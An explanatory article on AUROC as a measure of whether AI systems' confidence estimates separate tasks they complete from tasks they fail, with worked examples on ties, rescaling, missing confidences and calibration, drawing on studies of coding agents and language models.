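# AUROC as a test of AI self-confidence, and its pitfalls on small or imbalanced task sets

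## What does it mean for an AI to know which tasks it will fail?

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups of cases. Doctors use it to assess diagnostic tests. One use in AI research is to check whether a system's confidence predicts its success. Researchers collect a success probability for each task in a set, let the system attempt the tasks, and check whether the tasks it completed had higher probabilities than the tasks it failed. AUROC is 1 if every success had higher confidence than every failure, and around 0.5 if confidence had nothing to do with the result.

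Software repair is well suited to testing this because tests can settle whether a repair works. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark where a typical fix changes about four files. An AI agent read each task, looked through the code without being able to run or change it, and estimated the probability of success. A coding agent built on the same model attempted the repair. In one example from the paper, the patch failed even though the estimate had risen from 72% before the work began to 78% partway through and 92% once the patch was complete.

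That one failure tells us very little about whether the 72% estimate was accurate. If the system's 72% estimates are accurate, about 28% of the tasks that receive them should fail. We need results from a whole set of tasks to judge the estimates.

A *confidence estimate* is a number for how likely the AI is to succeed at a task or to have answered correctly, either given by the AI or derived from its outputs. The *outcome* is success or failure, with no partial credit. The *success rate* is the share of tasks in the set that the AI completes. AUROC measures *discrimination*, the degree to which successes receive higher confidence than failures. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the observed frequency of success. If the estimates are well calibrated, the AI succeeds at about 80% of the tasks given 80% confidence.

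These properties come apart easily. Here are two made-up systems with ten tasks each.

| | Successes | Confidence on each success | Failures | Confidence on each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 | 80% | 2 | 80% |
| System B | 4 | 95% | 6 | 85% |

System A is perfectly calibrated, since it gives 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time, but its estimates don't help identify the two tasks it will fail. System B is very overconfident, with a mean confidence of 89% and a success rate of 40%. But it gives higher confidence to every task it completes than to any task it fails, so anyone who noticed the pattern could catch every failure with a cutoff at 90%.

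So by AUROC's standard, System B "knows" which tasks it will fail and System A doesn't. This is a thin sense of knowing, because it requires only that a system's confidence scores tend to be higher on the tasks it passes than on the tasks it fails.

A confidence estimate is also specific to a particular system and task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared small language models with a much stronger one on command-line tasks. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. That estimate was about right for GLM-5.2, which solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), but far too high for Qwen3.5-9B, which never solved it.

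### Where confidence estimates come from

The obvious way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it, either as a percentage or as a choice from a list of phrases. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question and its own earlier answer, then has it choose from ten phrases running from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists stated numbers as one of five sources of confidence. Another is hedging, where a second model reads the answer and scores words such as "probably" and "might".

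Token probabilities provide a measure of confidence without requiring an extra question to the model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each token it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as answers get longer. To correct for length, Tao and colleagues take the *n*th root of this probability, where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 multiply to 0.36, and the cube root is about 0.71.

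Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording was, which may have little to do with whether a long job worked out. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested them on coding agents that could take up to ten turns per task. In all nine pairings of model and programming environment, token probabilities had the worst discrimination of the four methods.

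Their alternative uses the model's internal states. One version averages the activations (the numbers inside the network) at each action the agent takes, compresses the average to 64 values, and fits a logistic regression to predict success from them. This works better, but the regression has to be trained on past runs with known outcomes, so its AUROC measures the model and the fitted predictor together. A model's activations can contain information about failure that the model is unable to report.

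The remaining source is agreement among repeated samples. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same question several times and use the share of samples that match the most common answer as its confidence. If six of eight samples agree, confidence is 0.75. They also combine agreement with stated confidence. If the six matching samples have an average stated confidence of 0.90, the plain average of the two signals is 0.825. Agreement is a coarse measure, since two samples can only agree or disagree. It also requires a full run per sample, and it suits short answers better than software patches, because two correct patches can look different.

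### Before, during and after the attempt

It matters when a model is asked for its confidence, as much as how. *CALIBER* (2026), which deals with models that reason before answering, distinguishes confidence before thinking, which estimates the chance of success given only the question, from confidence after answering, which estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, given the question, the reasoning and the answer.

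Suppose a system solves a certain task in 16 of 32 attempts. Before each attempt, the best possible estimate of success is 50%, because nothing yet distinguishes the attempts that will work from those that won't. Afterwards, a perfect reviewer could give 100% to the 16 that worked and 0% to the rest. If every task in a set were like this one, an ideal reviewer of finished work would reach an AUROC of 1, but even an ideal forecaster could not be expected to beat 0.5. A low AUROC for forecasts made before the attempts may therefore partly reflect luck that nobody could have foreseen.

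Kaddour and colleagues set up their agents along these lines:

- Before the attempt, the agent sees the task and the code.
- During it, the agent sees the work so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- Afterwards, the agent sees the proposed patch in place.

Papers use different names for these moments. Suvarna and colleagues call an estimate made before any action "prospective", as does *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026). In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) write "in-advance" and "after-the-fact".

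*Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses three separate prompts to get both confidence estimates from one model. The first asks the model how confident it is before it solves the problem. The second repeats the question and asks for a solution but doesn't mention confidence, so that the request for a rating is less likely to change how the model solves the problem. The third shows the model the question and its own answer, then asks for its confidence again.

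It is hard to ensure that a reasoning model predicts its success before attempting a task, because it can write out long hidden working before it replies. Asked for the odds of solving a short programming problem, it can solve the problem in that working and then rate its solution. Barkan and colleagues dealt with this by setting the reasoning allowance to zero for their 1,140 short Python tasks. In a separate experiment they allowed reasoning, but the tasks were software repairs that took many tool calls and could not be finished in the hidden working alone.

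An agent that estimates its chance of success during a run could rate its next step or the whole job. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) has the agent estimate at every step the probability that the run will eventually succeed. Hathidara argues that the final result can be judged clearly, while a single step often can't, because long tasks have many valid routes.

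Later estimates draw on more information, but the evidence is mixed on whether they are better. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that confidence after answering usually predicts correctness better than confidence before, by a modest margin that is largest in mathematics. With coding agents, Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite tendency, though 100 tasks were too few to establish it. They suspect that reviewers trust a patch because it looks plausible. That seems reasonable, since a wrong patch can look very much like a right one.

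### What the estimates are for

The simplest use of this knowledge is deciding which tasks to decline. If the gain from success equals the loss from failure, a task is worth attempting when the chance of success is above 50%. If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold rises to 75%. In an experiment based on this idea, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered, or $4.50 over the series.

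System B from the table would lose $2 at this game. It orders the tasks perfectly, but all its estimates are above 50%, so it would accept all ten tasks and win only four. With a cutoff at 90% it would earn $4. Discrimination makes a good cutoff possible, but someone still has to work out where to set it.

Confidence estimates can also determine which work goes to a person. Kaddour and colleagues describe a system that automatically accepts patches with high estimates and sends the doubtful ones to human reviewers. A team that can review only 20 patches a day could review the 20 with the lowest confidence, which requires only a ranking, not accurate values. Hathidara wants the agent to decide at each step whether to continue, abstain or call for help. Estimates made during a run could also trigger an early stop, which saves money if the run would have failed but wastes good work if it would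 have succeeded.

A system can also use a model's confidence to choose which model handles a task. Suvarna and colleagues envision small models that run cheaply on a personal device and pass hard tasks to a stronger model. This arrangement fails if the small model assigns 88% confidence to tasks it never solves.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows that a less accurate AI adviser with better discrimination can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one. Suppose a person gets 70% of questions right alone. One AI adviser is right 80% of the time but always sounds equally sure. With nothing else to go on, the person should follow it every time and will score 80%. Another adviser is right only 70% of the time, but is confident exactly when it is right. The person can follow it when it is confident and answer the other questions alone. If they get 70% of those right, as usual,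 they will score 70% plus 70% of the remaining 30%, which is 91%. Real advisers don't separate their right and wrong answers this perfectly, but Li and Steyvers observed such reversals in an experiment with 110 people judging which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation. In their model, the advantage disappears when the person is only guessing, because they then have no useful judgement to fall back on.

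### From radar to language models

The "receiver" in the name is a radar receiver. According to *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, engineers first used ROC plots around the Second World War to tell real objects from false blips. Researchers in signal detection theory, the study of how observers pick out faint signals from noise, soon adopted them. *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists’ performance by visual search task* recounts that Lusted brought the method into radiology in 1971. It was appealing there because radiologists could rate how suspicious an image looked instead of answering yes or no.

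Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave an interpretation of the area under the curve that is still used: the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient's scan is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy patient's, with ties counting as half. In their example, one reader rated 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The area was 0.893, which means a chance of about 89%. For AI confidence, successes replace diseased patients and failures replace healthy ones.

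Unlike the radiologist, who rates something in the world, the AI rates its own performance. Psychologists had already studied this kind of self-rating in people. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe the "type 2" ROC curve, which tests whether people are more confident when their own answers are right. They separate this ability from bias, the general tendency to feel sure or unsure, much as discrimination differs from overconfidence. Machine learning adopted AUROC separately. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, examined it as a way to evaluate learning algorithms.

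*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, is the early landmark on this question for language models. It studied two kinds of confidence. For P(True), the model proposed an answer and then judged how likely that answer was to be correct. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the researchers trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They used AUROC for both, but noted in their glossary that it "is indifferent to calibration", so they also reported calibration error. In a footnote, they added that the P(IK) model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it can answer the question itself.

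## How is AUROC computed from confidences and outcomes?

AUROC needs two facts about each task: how confident the AI was and whether it succeeded. There are three ways to get from those facts to the number: comparing successes with failures one pair at a time, ranking all the tasks, and measuring the area under the ROC curve. All three give the same answer, and a small made-up example shows why. An AI attempts ten tasks, completes six and fails four, with these confidences in percent:

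- Successes: 95, 90, 90, 80, 70, 60
- Failures: 90, 75, 60, 40

### Comparing pairs

Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. A pair scores 1 if the success had the higher confidence, 0 if the failure did, and ½ if the two confidences were equal.

| | Failure at 90 | Failure at 75 | Failure at 60 | Failure at 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
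| Success at 90 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3½ |
| Success at 90 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3½ |
| Success at 80 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Success at 70 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Success at 60 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 5½ | 6 | 17½ |

The successes win 16 pairs, lose 5 and tie 3. That makes 17.5 points out of 24, so AUROC is 0.729.

The general formula, as in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019), covers *m* successes with confidences x₁ to xₘ and *n* failures with confidences y₁ to yₙ:

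AUROC = (1 / mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here s is 1 if xᵢ is greater than yⱼ, ½ if they are equal, and 0 if xᵢ is smaller. Counting a tie as half gives the same result, on average, as settling each tie with a coin flip.

AUROC is computed only from pairs of one success and one failure. If the AI succeeds at every task, there are no such pairs, so AUROC is undefined.

The outcome is whether the AI's answer was correct, which is easy to confuse with the answer itself. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) had models judge claims true or false, so a model that rejected a false claim had succeeded. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) had models judge whether students' explanations met a marking criterion. 25% of the explanations met it, but the models judged about 90% of all the explanations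 correctly, so about 90% of the outcomes were successes. Using "met the criterion" as the outcome would instead test whether the models were more confident about explanations that met the criterion than about those that didn't.

### Ranking the tasks

Counting pairs gets slow for large sets, since 3,000 successes and 3,000 failures make nine million pairs. Sorting the tasks once by confidence and using their ranks is quicker.

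In the example, the task at 40 has rank 1. The two tasks at 60 share ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5. The tasks at 70, 75 and 80 have ranks 4, 5 and 6. The three at 90 share ranks 7, 8 and 9, so each gets 8, and the task at 95 has rank 10. The ranks of the six successes add up to 10 + 8 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2.5 = 38.5.

A success's rank reflects how many tasks lie below it, including other successes. We only want the failures. Six successes compared among themselves always contribute 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, so subtracting 21 leaves the comparisons with failures: 38.5 − 21 = 17.5. Dividing by 24 gives 0.729 again. If R is the sum of the successes' ranks, the general formula is:

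AUROC = (R − m(m + 1)/2) / mn

The numerator is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which is used to test whether one group tends to have larger values than another. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) gives an equivalent formula for AUROC that uses average ranks. In the example, the successes have an average rank of 6.417 and the failures 4.125. Dividing the difference by the number of tasks, ten, and adding 0.5 gives 0.729.

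### Drawing the ROC curve

Suppose someone trusts the AI on every task where its confidence is at or above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of successes they trust, and the false positive rate is the share of failures they trust. At a threshold above 95 they trust nothing, so both rates are zero. Each time the threshold drops to the next confidence value, the two rates give another point on the ROC curve.

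| Threshold | Successes trusted | True positive rate | Failures trusted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 95 | 1 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 3 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 75 | 4 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 5 | 0.833 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The horizontal axis shows the false positive rate and the vertical axis shows the true positive rate. Lowering the threshold moves the curve straight up if it adds only successes, straight right if it adds only failures, and diagonally if it adds both, as it does at 90 and 60.

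*Optimizing ROC Curves with a Sort-Based Surrogate Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2021) finds the area under the curve with the trapezoid rule, which multiplies the width of each step to the right by the curve's average height over that step and adds the results. The example has four steps, each 0.25 wide.

- From 0 to 0.25, the height rises from 0.167 to 0.500, an average of 0.333. The area is 0.083.
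- From 0.25 to 0.50, the height is 0.667. The area is 0.167.
- From 0.50 to 0.75, the height rises from 0.833 to 1, an average of 0.917. The area is 0.229.
- From 0.75 to 1, the height is 1. The area is 0.250.

The total is 0.729, which matches the pair count because each strip's average height equals one failure's column total in the table of pairs, divided by 6. For example, the strip for the failure at 90 has an average height of 0.333, and that failure's column adds up to 2 out of 6. The other columns, 4, 5½ and 6 out of 6, match the average heights of the other strips.

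The curve also contains information that the area leaves out. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that the curve bends only downwards, with no dents, exactly when the success rate never falls as confidence rises. The example has a dent because the AI completed its one task at 80 but only two of its three tasks at 90. Ten tasks are far too few to draw a conclusion from that dent. In a large set, a deep dent would mean that some tasks with higher confidence were less likely to succeed than tasks with lower confidence.

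### What 0, 0.5 and 1 mean

AUROC is 1 when every success has higher confidence than every failure, and 0 when every success has lower confidence than every failure. It is 0.5 when, among all pairs of one success and one failure, the success has the higher confidence as often as the failure does. An AI that gives every task the same confidence gets exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. One that gives random confidences gets 0.5 on average, though its score can differ noticeably from 0.5 on a small task set.

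Wang and colleagues give the range of AUROC as 0.5 to 1, but it can fall below 0.5 if the AI tends to be more confident when it fails. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* points out that reversing the score changes an area A to 1 − A, and suggests using the larger of the two to measure performance. That makes sense for a gene, which could be either more or less active in a given cancer. It would be a mistake for AI confidence, because a higher number is supposed to mean a better chance of success. Reporting 0.8 for a system that scored 0.2 would hide its tendency to be more confident on the tasks it failed.

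Confidences can contain information about success even when AUROC is 0.5, because AUROC measures only how often successes get higher confidence than failures. If all successes have 70% confidence, half the failures have 50% and the other half have 90%, then a success ranks above half the failures and below the other half, so AUROC is 0.5. But anyone who knew this pattern could identify every failure from its confidence.

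Researchers have no agreed way to describe values between 0.5 and 1 in words. Burleigh uses a common scale on which 0.7 to 0.8 is "acceptable", 0.8 to 0.9 "excellent" and anything higher "outstanding". On Gneiting and Vogel's scale, 0.65 to 0.75 is "moderate" and 0.75 to 0.85 "substantial". The example's 0.729 is therefore "acceptable" on the first scale and "moderate" on the second. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, quote published scales that differ more, with 0.65 rated "poor" on one and "acceptable" on another.

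White and colleagues found no clear origin or scientific basis for the cutoffs, and they found signs that the cutoffs do harm. They collected 306,888 AUROC values and confidence limits from the abstracts of medical papers and found too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. They suspect that some researchers reanalysed their data until the result passed a cutoff.

A grade also doesn't account for how the AUROC will be used. An AUROC of 0.75 could help someone decide which patches to review first but be far too low for someone who wants to merge patches without review.

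### Why rescaling changes nothing

All three calculations use only the order of the confidences. If we halve every confidence in the example, each success still ranks above, level with or below the same failures, so AUROC is still 0.729. The same is true of any *strictly increasing* rescaling, meaning one that keeps higher numbers higher. Halving cuts the average confidence from 75% to 37.5% while the success rate stays at 60%, so an overconfident system and an underconfident one get the same AUROC if they rank the tasks the same way.

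This property is useful when confidences come in different forms. The widely used scikit-learn function *sklearn.metrics.roc_auc_score* accepts either probabilities or a model's raw scores, and both give 0.99 in the documentation's example on breast cancer data. If an AI picks its confidence from a list of phrases, researchers can number the phrases in order or give them percentages in the same order, and AUROC will be the same. Del and colleagues chose AUROC partly because it doesn't require confidences to behave like probabilities. Stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and agreement among samples comes in coarse steps.

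The rescaling has to be the same for every task. The length correction for token probabilities varies with the answer's length, because it takes the *n*th root of the probability of an *n*-token answer. Suppose one answer has two tokens and a probability of 0.36, and another has ten tokens and a probability of 0.30. The correction turns these into 0.60 and 0.89, which reverses their order. Correcting for length can therefore change AUROC, unlike taking the logarithm of every probability.

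Rounding can also change AUROC, because it can make different confidences equal. If we round the example's confidences down to the nearest ten, the success at 95 ties with the failure at 90 instead of ranking above it, which subtracts half a point, and the success at 70 ties with the failure originally at 75, which adds half a point. The total stays at 17.5, with five ties instead of three, but with other confidences it could go up or down.

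### How to count ties

Ties matter more for AI confidence than for most medical measurements, because a model prompted for a percentage tends to output one of a few round numbers. The example has only three tied pairs, but counting them as losses gives an AUROC of 16/24, or 0.667, and counting them as wins gives 19/24, or 0.792.

When a threshold adds tied successes and failures together, the data give the points on the ROC curve before and after the tie but don't determine the path between them. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) illustrates this with six cases. Going right and then up counts the ties as losses, going up and then right counts them as wins, and the straight line used by the trapezoid rule counts them as half a win each.

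A program that doesn't handle ties correctly can produce any of these answers. Suppose it sorts the tasks by confidence and then moves the threshold past one task at a time, even when several have the same confidence. The example's AUROC is then 0.792 if the successes come first in the file and 0.667 if the failures do.

The choice matters most when there are only two confidence values. Suppose the AI in the example can only say "high" or "low", and says "high" whenever its confidence is at least 80. It says "high" for four of the six successes and one of the four failures. The true positive rate is 4/6, or 0.667. The true negative rate, the share of failures rated "low", is 3/4, or 0.75. There are 12 wins, 2 losses and 10 ties, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.708, the average of the two rates.

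When confidence takes only two values, AUROC is always the average of the true positive rate T and the true negative rate N. A random pair is a win with probability T × N and a tie with probability T(1 − N) + (1 − T)N, and adding half the tie probability to the win probability gives (T + N)/2. If ties count as losses, the result is only T × N. In the example that is 0.5, the score expected from random guessing, even though the signal is fairly useful.

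*ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) works through a case with 169 observations. The test is positive for 50 of the 85 cases that have the condition and negative for 52 of the 84 that don't. AUROC is 0.604 if ties count as half and 0.364 if they count as losses. When Muschelli ran these data through common software, four R packages, scikit-learn, SAS and one Stata command gave 0.604, but another Stata command gave 0.364.

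Muschelli sees merit in the lower figure because two values give only one real threshold, and a diagonal line suggests choices that nobody has. Gneiting and Vogel defend the diagonal because someone can reach any point on it by choosing randomly between two thresholds. In the ten-task example, a user could trust the task at 95 and flip a coin to decide whether to trust each task at 90. On average, that gives a point halfway between the first two thresholds.

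Muschelli is right that the line can mislead as a picture of the available choices, since few people would want to run a system by coin flip. But half credit for ties is better for measuring ranking. If ties counted as losses, an AI that gave every task the same confidence would score 0, the same as one that ranked every task backwards. With half credit, the first AI scores 0.5 because its confidence is uninformative, while the second still scores 0 because its confidence is informative but reversed.

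Even with half credit, ties limit how high AUROC can go. If a share *t* of the pairs are ties, they contribute *t*/2, so AUROC can't exceed 1 − *t*/2. For instance, if half the successes and half the failures have a confidence of 95%, at least a quarter of all pairs are ties, so AUROC can't exceed 0.875.

### Models that use only a few numbers

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, measured how few numbers models use. They tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four sets of short classification tasks:

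- SST-2, with 872 film reviews to label positive or negative
- SST-5, with 2,210 film reviews to label on a five-point scale
- 6,000 questions from Yahoo! Answers, to sort into ten topics
- 8,604 pairs of an Amazon search and a product, to sort into four levels of relevance

On SST-2, Qwen3-32B gave only eight distinct confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its answers were exactly 95. It used 11 or 12 values on each of the other sets, which have thousands of tasks. Letting the models reason first didn't fix this, and neither did asking for a number from 0 to 9.

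When confidences take few distinct values, there are few thresholds to choose from. On SST-2, rejecting the 205 least confident labels gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, and the next available threshold rejected 345 labels and gave 98.7%. A user who needed 98% therefore had to reject 140 more labels.

The paper's main warning is about a different measure, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. To draw this curve, researchers reject a growing share of the least confident answers and plot the accuracy of the rest. The area depends on how they join the points. Linear interpolation draws straight lines between them, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy flat until the next real threshold. The table gives Qwen3-32B's averages over the four datasets, with each method's rank in brackets.

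| Source of confidence | Accuracy-rejection area, linear | Accuracy-rejection area, stepwise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 0.573 (5) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 0.661 (3) |
| Stated confidence, when giving two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 0.689 (1) |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 0.678 (2) |
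| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0.623 (4) |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement among samples fell from first to last of four methods. Token probabilities, which rarely tie, didn't change.

Linear interpolation inflates the area under the accuracy-rejection curve when confidences are tied. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always gives the same confidence. Its curve has one real point, 70% accuracy with nothing rejected, and by convention ends at 100% accuracy with everything rejected. A straight line between the two points gives an area of 0.85, while the stepwise version gives 0.70, about what random confidences would give. Agreement among four samples can take at most four values, so linear interpolation inflates its area a great deal.

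AUROC does not have this problem. With linear interpolation, the same model gets 0.5, as an uninformative system should. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation for threshold-based measures generally and, citing Muschelli, write that it is already the default for AUROC. But Muschelli found that most software counts ties as half, which amounts to linear interpolation. Following the stepwise advice for AUROC would penalise ties. If the AUROC figures in the table come from scikit-learn's function, which the paper describes as correct, they already use half credit, and agreement among samples still ranks last.

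Someone using AUROC faces the same shortage of thresholds, but the AUROC value doesn't show it. In one of Merdjanovska and colleagues' results, AUROC changed little when they replaced each stated percentage with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by the model's probability for each digit. Suppose the model writes "95", with probabilities of 80% for 9 and 20% for 8 as the first digit, and 70% for 5 and 30% for 0 as the second. The first digit contributes 88 and the second 3.5, so the new confidence is 91.5.

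This broke ties by raising the number of distinct confidence values on SST-2 from 8 to 630. The confidences became much more practical to use, since a user who wanted at least 98% accuracy now had to reject 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. But their ranking improved only slightly, with average AUROC over the four datasets rising from 0.661 to 0.670.

Using more distinct confidence values doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC. Burleigh compared three small models on 2,100 marking decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 13 distinct values and had an AUROC of 0.857, while GPT-5.4 nano used 36 and had an AUROC of 0.757. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used three, nearly all close to 100%, and had an AUROC of 0.678. That is well above chance, but three values allow only two thresholds that separate any decisions. When Burleigh used the confidences to send doubtful decisions to a larger model, no threshold brought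 the Gemini pair's accuracy close enough to the larger model's to meet the study's target.

### Missing and malformed confidences

Sometimes a model gives no confidence, or writes something a program can't read. Researchers then have to drop the task, ask again or fill in a number. Filling in 50% usually isn't neutral for AUROC, even though it means success and failure are equally likely, because AUROC depends on how that 50% ranks among the other confidences. In the ten-task example, nine of the ten confidences are above 50%, so filling in 50% amounts to predicting failure.

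The table shows what happens to the example's AUROC of 0.729 if one confidence goes missing.

| Missing confidence | AUROC after filling in 50 | AUROC after dropping the task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure at 90 | 0.896 | 0.861 |
| Success at 95 | 0.604 | 0.675 |
| Failure at 40 | 0.729 | 0.639 |

In a larger set, the effect depends on which tasks lack a confidence. Suppose an agent's stated confidences are all above 50 and unrelated to success, so AUROC should be 0.5. If a quarter of the failures have no confidence, perhaps because the agent crashed, filling in 50 puts them below every success and raises AUROC to 0.625, even though the agent's self-assessment is as uninformative as before.

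If confidences are missing at random, filling in the default of 50 pulls AUROC towards 0.5 instead. For example, if a system has an AUROC of 0.80 and all its confidences are above 50, losing a random 10% of them from both successes and failures lowers its AUROC to about 0.74 once the gaps are filled.

Dropping tasks that lack a usable confidence avoids inventing numbers, but the AUROC then describes only the tasks that remain. This hardly matters when few tasks are dropped. Del and colleagues, for example, discarded malformed samples and removed a question only if it had no valid sample left, which happened for less than 1% of questions. Dropping tasks can change the result a lot if an agent reports no confidence on a tenth of its tasks and failed most of those.

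A confidence on the wrong scale is harder to notice because it doesn't cause an error. If the AI writes 0.95 when its other confidences are percentages, its most confident success drops to the bottom of the ranking. In the example, this one mistake lowers AUROC from 0.729 to 0.563.

Researchers should decide how to handle missing confidences before they see the results. White and colleagues list trying out different ways of filling in missing data among the practices that can inflate AUROC. Reporting how many confidences were missing among the successes and how many among the failures also lets readers work out how much the choice could matter. Changing the confidence of one failure can move AUROC by at most 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of failures, so with four failures it can move AUROC by at most 0.25.

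## Does a high AUROC mean the confidence can be trusted as a probability?

No. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can be high even when they are far from the real chances of success. In the ten-task example, the *overconfidence gap* (mean confidence minus success rate) is 75 − 60 = 15 percentage points. Halving every confidence changes the gap to −22.5 points but leaves AUROC at 0.729.

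*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data from 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would get an estimate of 1% or less. Advanced surgery is often recommended at estimates of 10% or more, which no woman would reach. The model's actual estimates were also too low, though far less so, as 23% more women had malignant tumours than it predicted.

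Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. Like System A, an AI that gave 60% to all ten tasks would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. According to *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021), this constant forecast is the only calibrated forecast with no discrimination. Calibrated confidences that vary must have some discrimination, but how much depends on the tasks.

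### How the tasks limit AUROC

Suppose half the tasks in a set have a true success chance of 60% and the other half 40%, and an AI knows these chances exactly. With 100 tasks, we would expect these results:

| Confidence | Tasks | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The 50 successes and 50 failures make 2,500 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 30 × 30 = 900 of them and the lower confidence in 20 × 20 = 400. The other 1,200 are ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (900 + 600) / 2,500 = 0.60.

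This AI can't improve on that score, even though it looks poor. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) cites a proof that ranking cases by their true chances gives the highest AUROC possible with the same information. If the true chances were 90% and 10% instead, an AI that knew them exactly would score 0.90. The score would be higher because the tasks would be easier to tell apart, not because the AI knew its own chances any better.

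Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, works out the AUROC of a perfectly calibrated forecaster when the true chances are spread evenly over a range. If *w* is the width of the range and *m* is the average chance, then:

AUROC = 0.5 + w / (12 × m(1 − m))

An AI that knows its exact chance of success on each task would get an AUROC of 0.63 if those chances were spread evenly between 30% and 70%, and 0.83 if they were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. So an AUROC of 0.63 could come from an AI that knows its chances perfectly on tasks of similar difficulty, or from one that knows little about its chances on tasks of widely varying difficulty. Running each task several times helps to distinguish these cases, because it shows how much the true chances vary.

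### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the tasks into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving bins with more tasks more weight:

ECE = Σ (tasks in bin / all tasks) × |success rate in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Here are the ten tasks in bins ten points wide:

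| Confidence | Tasks | Mean confidence | Success rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49% | 1 | 40% | 0% | 40 |
| 60 to 69% | 2 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| 70 to 79% | 2 | 72.5% | 50% | 22.5 |
| 80 to 89% | 1 | 80% | 100% | 20 |
| 90 to 100% | 4 | 91.25% | 75% | 16.25 |

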